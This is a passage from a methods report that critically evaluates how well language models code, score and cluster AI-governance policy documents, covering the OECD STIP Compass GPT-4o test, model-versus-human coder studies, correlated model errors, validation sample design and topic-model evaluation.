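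The models' scores could still contain useful information. A model that ranked the 15 activities in the same order as the experts but always scored them a point and a half too high would also do badly on this measure, and subtracting the excess would correct it. A correlation between the models' and experts' scores would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only absolute differences. Semitsu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their prompt, which had no detailed scoring guide or scored examples, and they may well be right. They conclude that the tool should draft summaries and point out possible differences for people to review.

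The team also reports high agreement among the three experts and infers that the task is well defined for people who know the field. In the printed scores, pairs of experts differed by about 0.8 points on average, and the standard deviation of the three scores exceeded 1 on 8 of the 30 comparisons. The experts were therefore closer to one another than the models were to them, but far from unanimous. For instance, they scored the Trump plan 0, 2 and 3 on security across the AI lifecycle.

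Even this level of agreement is not independent evidence, because the experts worked from the activities that ChatGPT-5.2 had extracted, a model's summary of each document, and its description of the difference. Three people who read the same short paragraph comparing two documents will tend to choose similar numbers, whether or not the paragraph is accurate. The summaries probably also brought the experts' scores closer to the models', so the gap might have been larger if the experts had read the documents themselves. To find out, the institute would need to give the original documents to researchers who had not seen any model output, which would be slow but feasible for two pairs.

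### GPT-4o fills in a policy survey

The OECD and the European Commission run a survey of science, technology and innovation policy every two years and publish the answers in a database called STIP Compass. Government officials describe each of their country's policy initiatives, assign it codes from fixed lists, and usually attach links to official web pages. After the 2025 edition, the database held 8,700 initiatives from 64 countries and territories (Tomoe, Howoldt and colleagues, 2025, *Overarching analysis of the 2025 EC-OECD STIP Survey data*).

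Most of these policies concern research funding and business innovation, but some cover AI governance. One example is Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal institutions, which requires an assessment of an algorithm's impact before the algorithm is used. It is coded as regulation and soft law and as a standards measure, with civil society, national government and firms of any size as its targets and "Ethics of emerging technologies" as its theme.

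Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, tested whether GPT-4o could answer the survey questions in place of officials. They used 845 initiatives from Canada, Finland, Germany, Korea, Spain and Türkiye. For each initiative, GPT-4o received the text of the linked pages, which the OECD had downloaded, along with the survey questions and code lists. It returned the codes it judged relevant, with a short reason for each, and wrote a description and a list of objectives. If the text was too long to fit, the model first summarised it in pieces. Another instance of GPT-4o then checked whether the text supported each answer. The models cost €447 in total.

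Unlike monitoring, this test did not require GPT-4o to search for anything, because the officials had already found the initiatives and chosen the web pages. As with the frozen lists in Japan, the test covers only a step in the middle of the process.

### What "84 to 95%" counts

The paper's abstract reports "high agreement for structured indicators (84–95%)". This is the share of initiatives on which GPT-4o and the officials shared at least one code, so wrong or missing codes don't lower the score as long as one code matches. If officials gave the Canadian directive its three target groups and the model answered "national government, teachers, PhD students, private investors and technology transfer offices", the directive would count as a success.

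A model that assigns many codes therefore has an advantage, and GPT-4o assigned more than the officials did. It gave the 845 initiatives 2,336 policy instruments (types of measure, such as grants, tax relief or regulation), compared with the officials' 1,281. It also assigned about 59% more themes and 23% more target groups.

The more codes each side gives, the more likely they are to share one by chance. There are 33 target groups. If the officials chose 5 of them for a policy and the model picked 6 at random, the model's first pick would miss with probability 28/33, its second with probability 27/32, and so on. All six would miss about 34% of the time, so a random answer would share at least one code about two times in three. With the actual averages, nearer 4.5 and 5.6, the figure is about 60%.

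Chance agreement is much less likely for instruments. There are 28 codes, and the officials assigned about 1.5 per policy and the model about 2.8, so random picks would share at least one only about 15% of the time. The 85% agreement on instruments is therefore far more impressive than the 95% for target groups.

| | Instruments | Target groups | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes in use | 28 | 33 | 57 |
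| Codes per policy, officials | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Codes per policy, GPT-4o | 2.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Share of policies with at least one code in common | 85% | 95% | 84% |
| Share expected from random picks | about 15% | about 60% | about 13% |
| Range of F1 scores that fit these figures | 0.40 to 0.71 | 0.19 to 0.89 | 0.29 to 0.77 |

The chance figures are based on picking every code with equal probability, but both the officials and GPT-4o used a few codes heavily and many rarely. A program that always gave the most common codes would therefore do better than random picks, and how much better depends on how uneven the use was.

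The last row shows that the headline figures are compatible with a wide range of accuracy. If GPT-4o and the officials shared an instrument code on 85% of the 845 initiatives, they shared at least 718 instrument codes in total, and at most 1,281, the number the officials assigned. Treating the officials' codes as correct, between 31% and 55% of GPT-4o's instrument codes were right, which gives an F1 score between 0.40 and 0.71. For target groups, the range is so wide that a nearly perfect coder or a very poor one could have scored 95%.

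Some of the additional codes may have been reasonable, because the model was told to list every code relevant to the text, while an official might pick only the main one. The officials' codes may also have been out of date, since the OECD (2024) fills in each country's form with its previous answers and asks national contacts to confirm them. Even if the officials' codes were a perfect standard, the "at least one" measure would not show whether the extra codes were right.

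Cole and colleagues also calculated an agreement score for each code. Agreement was highest on concrete codes such as tax relief for firms' research, public research institutes and net-zero energy, and lowest on procurement programmes, firms of any age and "public research debates". "Firms of any age" could apply to almost any business policy that doesn't mention age, so whether a coder uses it is mostly a matter of habit. The MIT project had similar trouble with governance failure, which also has a vague boundary. Codes that matter for AI governance, such as ethics of emerging technologies, are vaguer than tax relief, though the paper doesn't single out their scores.

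### Objectives and missing pages

GPT-4o did much worse at identifying policies' objectives. In another prompt, GPT-4o compared its own free-text answers with the officials' and rated the overlap as full, high, low or none. Descriptions overlapped fully or highly in about 75% of cases, compared with 42% for objectives. About 36% of objectives had no overlap.

Cole and colleagues interpret this as a difference in emphasis. GPT-4o tended to describe the steps for carrying out a policy, because web pages spell those out, while officials gave the broader aim. This is plausible for the pairs with low overlap but generous for the third of pairs with no overlap. An official may know that a grant scheme exists to stop researchers from moving abroad, while the scheme's web page may only explain how to apply. This is an important weakness for monitoring. Someone who wants to know whether governments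 are shifting from AI safety towards competitiveness needs the aim of each policy, which a count of grants and guidelines won't show.

Many policies could not be tested because they had too little text. The share of initiatives with no link, or with a link to fewer than about 100 words, was 25% in Germany, 27% in Korea, 30% in Canada, 31% in Spain, 32% in Finland and 47% in Türkiye. A tool that reads only the web would have little information about these policies, and a map built from its results would make Türkiye look less active than Germany because more of its initiatives lack usable text.

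For another group of initiatives, ranging from 6% in Canada to 20% in Korea, the pipeline had enough text but could not extract any relevant instrument. Cole and colleagues left these out of the 845. The pages may not have contained the information, but a blank is still a miss for someone who needs the survey filled in. The published percentages imply roughly 180 such initiatives. Counting them as misses would lower the instrument figure from 85% to about 70%. As a share of all initiatives in the six countries, including those without usable pages, it would be a little under half.

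### A 98% score against its own answers

The paper's highest score, an F1 of 98.1%, comes from cross-validation. Cole and colleagues trained several models on most of the codes that GPT-4o had produced and tested whether the models could predict the rest. A fine-tuned GPT-4o got the top score, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 98.0% and the much smaller Mistral 7B at 91.9%. The team dropped codes that appeared fewer than five times, which made the task easier.

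The answer key in this exercise is GPT-4o's own output, not the officials' codes. If GPT-4o had wrongly coded every text containing the word "innovation" as aimed at small firms, a model trained on that output would quickly learn the rule and score close to 100%. The 98% shows that GPT-4o applied its codes consistently enough for other models to learn them. This rules out random coding, which would be useless, but not consistent mistakes.

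Cole and colleagues say they used this procedure because there was no complete, agreed answer key. A more informative version would train a model on the officials' codes as well. If that model predicted the officials' codes poorly, the officials were inconsistent or relied on knowledge that is not in the web pages. If it predicted them well, GPT-4o's disagreements with the officials would look more like errors.

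### Old models and a disappearing comparison

Both tests used models that are now well behind the best. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) announced the addition of Mistral Large 3, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 Next in December of that year, and Nemotron Nano 3 joined the same cloud service that month. The Japanese test used these models for scoring, so it was only a few months behind when it appeared, though none of them was a leading commercial model. ChatGPT-5.2 did the extraction, which the team did not evaluate.

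The Finnish pilot ran from May to September 2024, according to VTT's *STIP Compass LLM* page, and Cole and colleagues published the results in conference proceedings almost two years later, in July 2026. By then OpenAI (2026) had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. VTT ran its test on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where standard deployments of the model's 2024 versions closed on March 31, 2026, according to a reply on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, so an official who reads the paper today can't easily use the system it describes.

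Neither paper includes results from a newer frontier model. *Automated Crosswalk Toward Greater Interoperability in AI Safety*, a presentation by the Japanese team (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and colleagues), extends the method to evaluation datasets, but its abstract gives no new accuracy results. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (November 2026) tests open-weight and commercial models on a different task, classifying how policy changes across 1,000 pairs of policy texts.

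Newer models would probably follow a scoring guide better and handle long pages without summarising them first. But they still couldn't read a page that doesn't exist, and they would still have to guess what "firms of any age" means to a Finnish official. A better model might also score worse on the "at least one" measure if it gave fewer unnecessary codes.

Repeating the OECD test would be cheap, but human answers given without AI help are getting harder to find. The 2025 survey was the first in which an AI tool filled in answers for officials to check, according to Tomoe and colleagues. *STIP Compass*, by Valenzuela, Keenan and Howoldt, describes how OECD staff also use language models to curate the data and summarise trends. If an official accepts a code that a model suggested, a later test will count it as a human answer that agrees with the model. The Japanese test had the same problem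 because its experts read model summaries. A fair rerun would need answers from before 2025, or a sample of officials who fill in the form without AI help. The older answers have been public for years, so a new model may have seen them in training.

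## Judging models when experts disagree with each other

The Japanese and OECD comparisons both scored models by how far their answers fell from human ones. This is fair when experts would mostly give the same answer, but on AI law they often don't. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts read the documentation of two AI systems and chose each one's risk level under the EU's AI Act. All five rated a hiring tool as high risk. The other system's level depended on a rule about biometric categorisation, and three experts chose high risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models can assess compliance with the same Act, three legal experts reviewed each excerpt of technical documentation. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like Cohen's kappa that allows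 more than two raters. The paper describes this as too low for strong conclusions.

When experts disagree, a model scored against one of them would lose marks for giving another's answer. A mismatch can mean that the model is wrong, that the expert is wrong, or that the codebook permits both answers, and an agreement score doesn't show which. Three studies from 2026 each handled this problem in a different way. One hid the source of each answer from the judge, one treated models as additional coders, and one had a senior researcher settle disputes.

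### A blind choice between human and model codes

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI assistant. Three trained people and five models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5) applied a codebook of 72 codes and could assign several to one message. The models did badly on the usual measure, Jaccard similarity, which is the overlap between two coders' choices. It averaged 0.52 between two humans but only 0.30 between a human and a model.

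The team then asked a researcher with a doctorate in education, who had not coded any messages, to judge 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The researcher could prefer one set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 515 of the 555 pairs that compared a human's codes with a model's, the researcher preferred one set, choosing the human's 265 times and the model's 250 times, nearly an even split.

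The overall split was even, but results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with humans, Gemini 3.5 Flash 58%, GPT-5.5 49%, GPT-4o 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 37%. Each figure comes from about a hundred comparisons and could be off by ten points, so only the two lowest differ reliably from an even split. The strong models were about as good as these coders, and there is no firm evidence that they were better.

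The models sometimes agreed poorly with the human coders because the coders were too cautious. The coders had aligned their readings over three rounds of practice, and for some codes they settled on an interpretation that the verifier thought too narrow. The models and coders therefore disagreed most where the models applied a code that the coders had left out, and the verifier often sided with the models. On other codes, the models were wrong because they applied the code too freely.

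| Code | Verifier backed it when a human applied it | Verifier backed it when a model applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered scaffolding (support adjusted to students' levels) | 86% | 27% |
| Generating summative assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Using multimedia for instruction | 71% | 35% |
| Special education | 64% | 64% |
| Research and source analysis | 33% | 62% |
| Language arts skills | 30% | 61% |
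| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |

Liu and colleagues identified 15 codes that need human coders, because the verifier backed the human's use of them two to five times as often as the model's. These codes all involve a purpose that the teacher did not state. For example, a coder has to infer that a test will grade a finished unit rather than check progress along the way. Models did well on codes with a visible cue in the wording, such as grading.

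The figures for single codes are rough. The median code had 18 disputed cases, so a rate of 61% could be off by more than 20 points. The verifier also compared whole sets of codes, so a code could gain or lose credit because of the others in its set. There was only one verifier, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have shared the coders' caution. The study shows that trained coders can agree with one another and still look wrong to an independent expert, but not how often this happens.

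### Models as extra coders

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* evaluates models without a verifier. The three political science doctoral students who ran it took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a UN speech presents climate change as a security threat. The students and 13 models then coded the same 100 texts per study, using identical codebooks. In the seven studies where the students agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The newer models therefore agreed with the students about as much as the students agreed with each other. The 165 crowd workers who coded some of the texts agreed with the students much less.

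This shows that the models could stand in for these coders, which is a weaker claim than saying they are accurate. Two people with an alpha of 0.28 are barely measuring the same thing, so a model that only matches them isn't measuring it reliably either. The students also skipped the usual training so that they would know no more than the models, and they wrote most of the codebooks with GPT-5.5's help from descriptions in the published articles. The models would probably have found a trained team harder to match. When the students rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and exclusions, their agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, but two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

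The finding that experts also split where models disagree comes from a smaller exercise within the study. Five specialists with doctorates coded texts from two of the 14 studies. For each of the two, the students picked the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts with the most model agreement and 60% on those with the least. Two people answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Each percentage rests on only 20 texts. The texts also came from the extremes of model agreement, so a moderately contested document would divide experts less than the texts with the least agreement did.

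### Sending the hard documents to people

Because experts are scarce, they can concentrate on the documents that a panel of models labels differently, and rewrite the codebook when the same disagreement recurs. *Observational Equivalence* recommends a similar workflow, in which people first code a small random sample by hand and then exclude any model that agrees with them much less than they agree with each other.

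However, a panel of three models would miss more than half of the texts that experts disagree on. The study's averages imply that three of the 13 models, picked at random, would disagree among themselves on about 40% of the texts that had divided the human coders, and on 12 to 14% of those that had not. Adding models would catch more of the contested texts but also give people more to read.

Repeated runs of a single model are cheaper but less dependable. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer on 41% of the texts that divided people and 11% of the others, which makes its instability a useful signal of human disagreement. Gemma 3 27B changed its answer on only 2% and 1%, so its stability indicated almost nothing. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) likewise found that models often repeat the same wrong answer, and that confident errors recur across models from different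 developers.

The worse failure is a shared error, because then no model dissents. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority answer served as the key. Kohli measured how many independent votes the panel was worth:

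Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine models (k = 9) and an average correlation between their errors of φ = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

In Kohli's data, triage that sent every split decision to a person would have caught about 90% of the majority vote's 280 errors, but the person would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 pairs. The models were unanimous on the other 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them, so about 29 shared errors would have been missed. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people find hard, so an ordinary archive should produce fewer splits.

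Results on legal questions are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote hides the disagreement that would have sent a question to a lawyer. More accurate models may not help much either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors coincide.

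A narrow codebook can also produce false agreement. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models produced 137 to 237 themes on average when they could name their own, but their deepest disagreements disappeared when they had to choose from an expert list of 17. Najera and colleagues conclude that the list suppressed the disagreements without resolving them.

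As a safeguard, someone can also read a random sample of the documents with unanimous labels. If 9% of those labels are wrong, as in Kohli's test, a sample of 50 will include at least one error more than 99% of the time.

### The humanitarian benchmark

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement than the other two studies. It tested 46 configurations of 20 models on 150 transcripts in which refugees describe needs that aid has not met. Two experienced coders independently assigned each transcript a main need from nine categories. They disagreed on 5.3% of transcripts, and a lead researcher settled those cases. Each model coded every transcript seven times, and the study used its most common answer. The best models matched the final human codes on 87 to 93% of transcripts. Reasoning settings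 mattered a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human codes on 71% of transcripts without extended thinking and 86% with it.

The transcripts help to explain the high scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them from outlines that listed the needs to mention, so most had an intended answer. The human coders agreed almost perfectly, which confirms that the task was fairly clear. KoboToolbox, which conducted the study, is also not a neutral judge, since it builds AI coding into its own data-collection software. Marston and colleagues disclose this and report every model's results, including the bad ones.

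The models' errors were concentrated in the less explicit categories. Of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely, 13 had disproportionate trouble with physical safety, and six tended to code discrimination as the service the person had been refused. None did well on "Other", the category for needs that the codebook doesn't list. Nine got between 80 and 91% of those transcripts right, and five got fewer than 80%.

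The study did not ask models to find new themes. For evidence on that, Marston and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical education transcripts by Jennings and colleagues, in which GPT-4o applied an existing codebook with 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 wrote its own codes, 31% matched those that people had written, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were not reasonable. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones should do better, but "better" is harder to define when no list of correct themes exists.

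### What carries over to AI governance

These percentages don't carry over to legislation. Teachers' messages and invented interviews are short, and most have one or two topics, while a statute can serve several purposes and its sponsors may disagree about which matter. But the kinds of labels that were harder to assign in those texts are probably harder to assign in legislation too. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters classified 87 requirements of the EU AI Act and agreed most on documentation duties and least on sources of risk specific to AI. GPT-4o was similarly weak on policies' objectives in the Finnish test. A model can reasonably tag laws that require incident reports, but people should decide whether a law mainly serves safety or competitiveness.

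The weakness on "Other" matters more for monitoring than it did for aid, because new developments belong in that category at first. Suppose a codebook written in August 2026 had a category for external audits. A model that prefers the nearest available category would have put the autumn's embedded assessors there, and the chart would have shown more audits instead of a new practice. Someone should regularly read the documents the model files under "Other", along with a few it files with low confidence.

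Experts in AI governance are scarce, so the people who write a codebook may also code the documents and judge the model. Their agreement with one another then partly reflects their shared history. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the outcomes of EU summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders using the same codebook reached only about 0.43. Much of what the first team knew was apparently never written down, and a model is in the same position as the independent coders. At least one coder should come from outside the project.

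### Designing a validation sample

A sound sample first covers the categories that the report's conclusions depend on, with roughly 100 documents in each. Tai and Li aimed for about that many per category in their final tests. If a tool's precision is around 80%, checking 100 flagged documents gives an estimate accurate to within about 8 percentage points. Very small samples give almost no information. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), which checked two automated labelers against 175 human-coded items, treats results for categories with fewer than five examples as anecdotal.

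Rare categories need a different approach, since a random sample contains few examples of them. For a category that a model had found in about 10% of responses, *The As-If Machine* (2026) drew 100 responses at random, then added 100 more that mixed random responses with ones the model had flagged. All 200 were shuffled so that coders couldn't tell them apart. *Quantifying Organizational Environmental Action from Web Data and Large Language Models* (2026) used only random sampling and needed 1,200 passages because environmental actions were so uncommon.

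Adding flagged documents to the sample improves the estimate of precision but doesn't measure what the model missed. A good compromise is to sample separately from documents that the main model flagged, documents that only another model flagged, and documents that no model flagged. Missed documents are most likely to be in the second group. The analyst then has to weight each group by its share of the archive, or the estimate of the tool's recall will be wrong.

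At least two people should code the original documents without seeing the model's answers or each other's. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after making their first judgment, because seeing it earlier can bias people towards it. This may have happened to the Japanese experts, who scored model-written summaries. Showing annotators the output afterwards is still useful, since the model sometimes found examples they had overlooked.

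Another expert should then settle the disputes by choosing between unlabelled answers in random order, as Liu and colleagues' verifier did, with the option of accepting both or neither. The expert should also see cases where the two coders agree with each other but not with the model, because reviewing only the coders' disagreements would leave their shared mistakes uncorrected. For each recurring dispute, Tai and Li read five to ten documents and decide whether the model, the human label or the codebook's wording is at fault, or whether the team needs a new rule. If the team changes the codebook, it has to test the new version on documents it did not use for the revision.

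Results should appear separately for each category, with precision, recall, the number of documents, and the two raters' agreement with each other and with the model. Where the raters disagree, it helps to score the model against each of them in turn. *A Few Pages of Markdown* does this, and its classifier's accuracy ranges from 67 to 85% depending on the rater. Some documents will remain contestable under any codebook. If 30 of 100 laws clearly fit a category and 10 could go either way, the share should be reported as 30 to 40%. The same labelled sample can later help correct counts over time.

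Two coders who each spend ten minutes per document would need about 130 hours in total to code 100 documents in each of four categories, not counting adjudication. A small team could start with the category that its main finding depends on, which would take each coder about two working days.

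## Sorting policy documents into topics

A codebook can't have a category for a practice that nobody has described yet. Clustering avoids this problem by grouping the documents first and naming the groups afterwards. Without correct labels to compare against, researchers have had to find other ways to test the quality of the groups.

### How a tool forms and names groups

Many current tools follow the steps of BERTopic, a free clustering program. An embedding model first turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Long documents usually need splitting before this step. For example, a 2024 EU directive on violence against women makes sharing sexual deepfakes a crime but is mostly about other things. A single vector for the whole directive would place it near domestic violence law and far from AI policy.

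The program then compresses the vectors to a few dimensions, because distances between texts become less informative in hundreds of dimensions. The usual method, UMAP, is designed to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours, but it distorts longer distances.

The next step is to group the documents. The k-means algorithm needs the analyst to choose the number of clusters, and it puts every document in one of them. HDBSCAN, which BERTopic uses, looks for dense regions and determines the number of clusters itself, but it treats documents in sparse regions as noise and leaves them unassigned. BERTopic's default minimum is ten documents per cluster, so the three autumn announcements about outside assessors would have been left unassigned or merged into a larger neighbouring cluster. Monitoring teams most want to find small groups like this early, so someone should read the unassigned documents.

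Finally, the program lists the words that are common in each cluster and rare elsewhere. A language model reads these words with a few sample documents and names the cluster. The name can change what readers think the cluster contains.

Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), an older method that uses no embeddings, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. It infers both from which words occur together. LDA can therefore describe a statute as 60% about privacy and 40% about procurement, which is often more accurate than assigning it to a single cluster. The analyst still has to choose the number of topics.

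### Asking the model for topics

A language model can also propose the topics directly. The TopicGPT method shows a model one text at a time, along with the topics found so far, and the model either assigns the text to an existing topic or adds a new one. This continues until 200 texts in a row have added no new topics. The method then merges similar topics and has a model assign every document to topics from the final list. The topics come with readable descriptions instead of keywords.

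Because the model is given only a sample when it writes the list, it can miss rare subjects. These methods also have trouble setting the right level of detail. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, ran two of them with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the topics, without the answer-key examples that the methods normally receive. On 3,080 banking queries that people had sorted into 77 categories, TopicGPT produced 5 topics and a method by Huang and He produced 131. On titles from 121 forums, they produced 30 and 2,764. A strong model evidently doesn't fix this, because the prompt doesn't specify how much detail the user wants.

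### Ten documents, three groupings

The right amount of detail is only part of the problem, because the same documents can also be grouped along different lines. Here are ten real policy documents:

| Document | Issuer | Instrument | Main AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (2025) | US | Law | Deepfakes |
| New York City's law on hiring tools (2021) | US | Law | Unfair decisions about workers |
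| Draft guidance on misuse of foundation models (2024) | US | Voluntary | Dangerous models |
| Directive on violence against women (2024) | EU | Law | Deepfakes |
| Platform Work Directive (2024) | EU | Law | Unfair decisions about workers |
| Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (2025) | EU | Voluntary | Dangerous models |
| Responsible AI in Recruitment (2024) | UK | Voluntary | Unfair decisions about workers |
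| Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety (2023) | UK | Voluntary | Dangerous models |
| Provisions on deep synthesis (2022) | China | Law | Deepfakes |
| Measures for labelling AI-generated content (2025) | China | Law | Deepfakes |

A trade lawyer would sort them by issuer, a compliance officer by instrument and a safety researcher by risk. All three would be right.

Researchers usually score a clustering against an answer key with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at every pair of documents and asks whether both groupings put the pair together:

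ARI = (pairs together in both − pairs expected by chance) / (average number of pairs together in each − pairs expected by chance)

An ARI of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The ten documents make 45 pairs. Sorting by issuer puts 8 pairs together and sorting by risk puts 12 together, but only one pair, the two Chinese documents, is together in both. Chance would give about 2.1 such pairs, so the ARI is (1 − 2.1) / (10 − 2.1), or about −0.14. If the answer key sorted by risk, a perfect clustering by issuer would score worse than random sorting.

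Published benchmarks also show that a clustering's score depends on which answer key it is compared with. Löwe and Silcock used a set of 2,974 requests to voice assistants that has two official answer keys, one with 60 intents and one with 18 broader domains. BERTopic found 67 clusters both times and scored 0.43 against the intents and 0.27 against the domains. Löwe and Silcock's own system lets the user state a purpose, such as grouping by issue type, and a range for the number of clusters. Leaving out the purpose lowered the system's adjusted Rand index by 0.05 on average, with the largest drops on collections that allow several sensible groupings.

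How policy documents are grouped can change an analyst's conclusions. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) applied BERTopic to the sentences of eight EU documents on AI. BERTopic produced 227 clusters, about 14% of them too incoherent to interpret, and experts in AI policy condensed the rest into 100 themes. Themes moved from ethics before the AI Act towards enforcement after it, while attention to the environment and the future of work declined. But all four earlier documents came from an advisory expert group, while the four later ones are the Act itself, two sets of Commission guidelines and a code of practice. Because the documents differ in issuer as well as date, the themes may have changed because EU policy changed, or because an advisory group has nothing to enforce.

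### ProxAnn: can people use the clusters?

Researchers can test clusters without an answer key by checking whether people can work out a cluster's topic and apply it to documents they haven't seen. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *PROXANN* on about 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 14,000 Wikipedia articles. They compared LDA, BERTopic and CTM (a neural topic model), each with about 50 topics, and sampled eight topics per method from each collection.

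At least four crowdworkers judged each topic. Each worker read seven documents and 15 keywords from the topic and named the category. The worker then scored seven more documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted that category, and ranked them. If a topic is good, the scores and rankings should agree with the method's estimate of how strongly each document belongs to it.

LDA, the oldest of the three, did best, followed by CTM and then BERTopic. For several BERTopic topics the correlation was negative, meaning people tended to think a document fitted the topic less well when the model rated it as more typical.

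For policy work, the workers' low agreement about bills is more worrying. Krippendorff's alpha for the fit scores was 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia, depending on the method, but 0.31 to 0.37 on bills. Hoyle and colleagues argue that low agreement is a sign of poor topics, since workers reached 0.80 on clusters built from Wikipedia's own categories. They didn't run this check on bills, though, and the workers weren't legal specialists, so they may have found bills harder to judge.

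The team then gave the same tasks to language models. On bills, five of the six models had a 61 to 67% chance of matching the other annotators' fit scores at least as well as a randomly chosen person did. The smallest Llama model had only a 30% chance. Using those five models would save money for anyone who would otherwise hire crowdworkers, but the human annotators barely agreed with each other on bills. On Wikipedia, where they agreed more, the same five models had a 52 to 57% chance.

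Models were less useful for ranking topics from best to worst. On bills, their rankings had correlations of 0.12 to 0.34 with the human ranking, compared with 0.09 between one person's ranking and everyone else's. Hoyle and colleagues also acknowledge that a model stands in for only one annotator, while the clearest sign of a bad cluster is disagreement among several people.

### BASS: which tool helps people learn?

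Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, tested four tools by what users learned from them. They recruited 120 people, 15 for each combination of tool and document collection. The two collections were congressional bills and 2,000 science fiction summaries that a language model had written around 16 chosen themes. Users answered questions such as how the government deals with water contamination, first from their own knowledge and then with a tool.

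The tools TopicGPT and LLooM use language models to propose topics without human help. BASS, the team's own tool, shows users a document with three suggested topics, which they can accept, change or reject. A classifier learns from about 50 of these decisions and sorts the remaining documents.

| Tool | Topics, bills | ARI, bills | Topics, science fiction | ARI, science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
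| LDA | 65 (fixed) | 0.27 | 65 (fixed) | 0.18 |
| TopicGPT | 73 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.14 |
| LLooM | 44 | 0.16 | 269 | 0.11 |
| BASS | 46 on average | 0.45 | 53 on average | 0.18 |

Answers improved with every tool, and automatic measures of answer quality and consistency mostly showed no significant difference between the tools. In blind pairwise comparisons, other people preferred answers from BASS users on both collections. On bills, they also preferred answers from users of all three model-based tools to those from LDA users. TopicGPT did worse on science fiction, where it produced one broad topic, "Science and Technology", and three vague subtopics.

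To help explain the results, the team asked GPT-4 to list likely topics for each collection without showing it any documents. More than 95% of its guesses for the bills were in the official list, but none of its guesses for the science fiction were. Congress's subjects are familiar, so a model can write a good topic list almost from memory. A new kind of governance arrangement is more like the science fiction because its topic is unfamiliar, so a monitoring tool that scores well on old bills may still file it under an existing topic such as "AI safety".

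BASS's win is less clear than it looks, because its users had to read and label documents, and the extra reading may have improved their answers. Li and colleagues also say the effort was excessive for simple collections. BASS users accepted 93% of the suggested topics on bills, compared with 62% on science fiction. A monitoring team can use that acceptance rate as a quick guide to whether a person needs to stay involved.

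LDA is a reasonable choice for sorting bills but a poor one for headlines. It did well in ProxAnn and BASS, but the two papers share several researchers and use the same archive of congressional bills, so their results aren't fully independent. LDA did much worse in Löwe and Silcock's tests, with an ARI of 0.20 on the banking queries against 0.56 for BERTopic. Those queries average 54 characters, so they contain very few words for LDA to count.

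### Why coherence scores mislead

Since human tests are expensive, most researchers use automatic coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words appear together. A common one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For words a and b:

NPMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of text windows that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score is 1 if the words only appear together and 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance. Words from a stock legal phrase can therefore score very highly without indicating what a bill is about.

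In the ProxAnn study, NPMI was essentially uncorrelated with human judgments of the topics. Its correlations with the two human rankings were 0.01 and −0.02 on bills, and slightly negative on Wikipedia.

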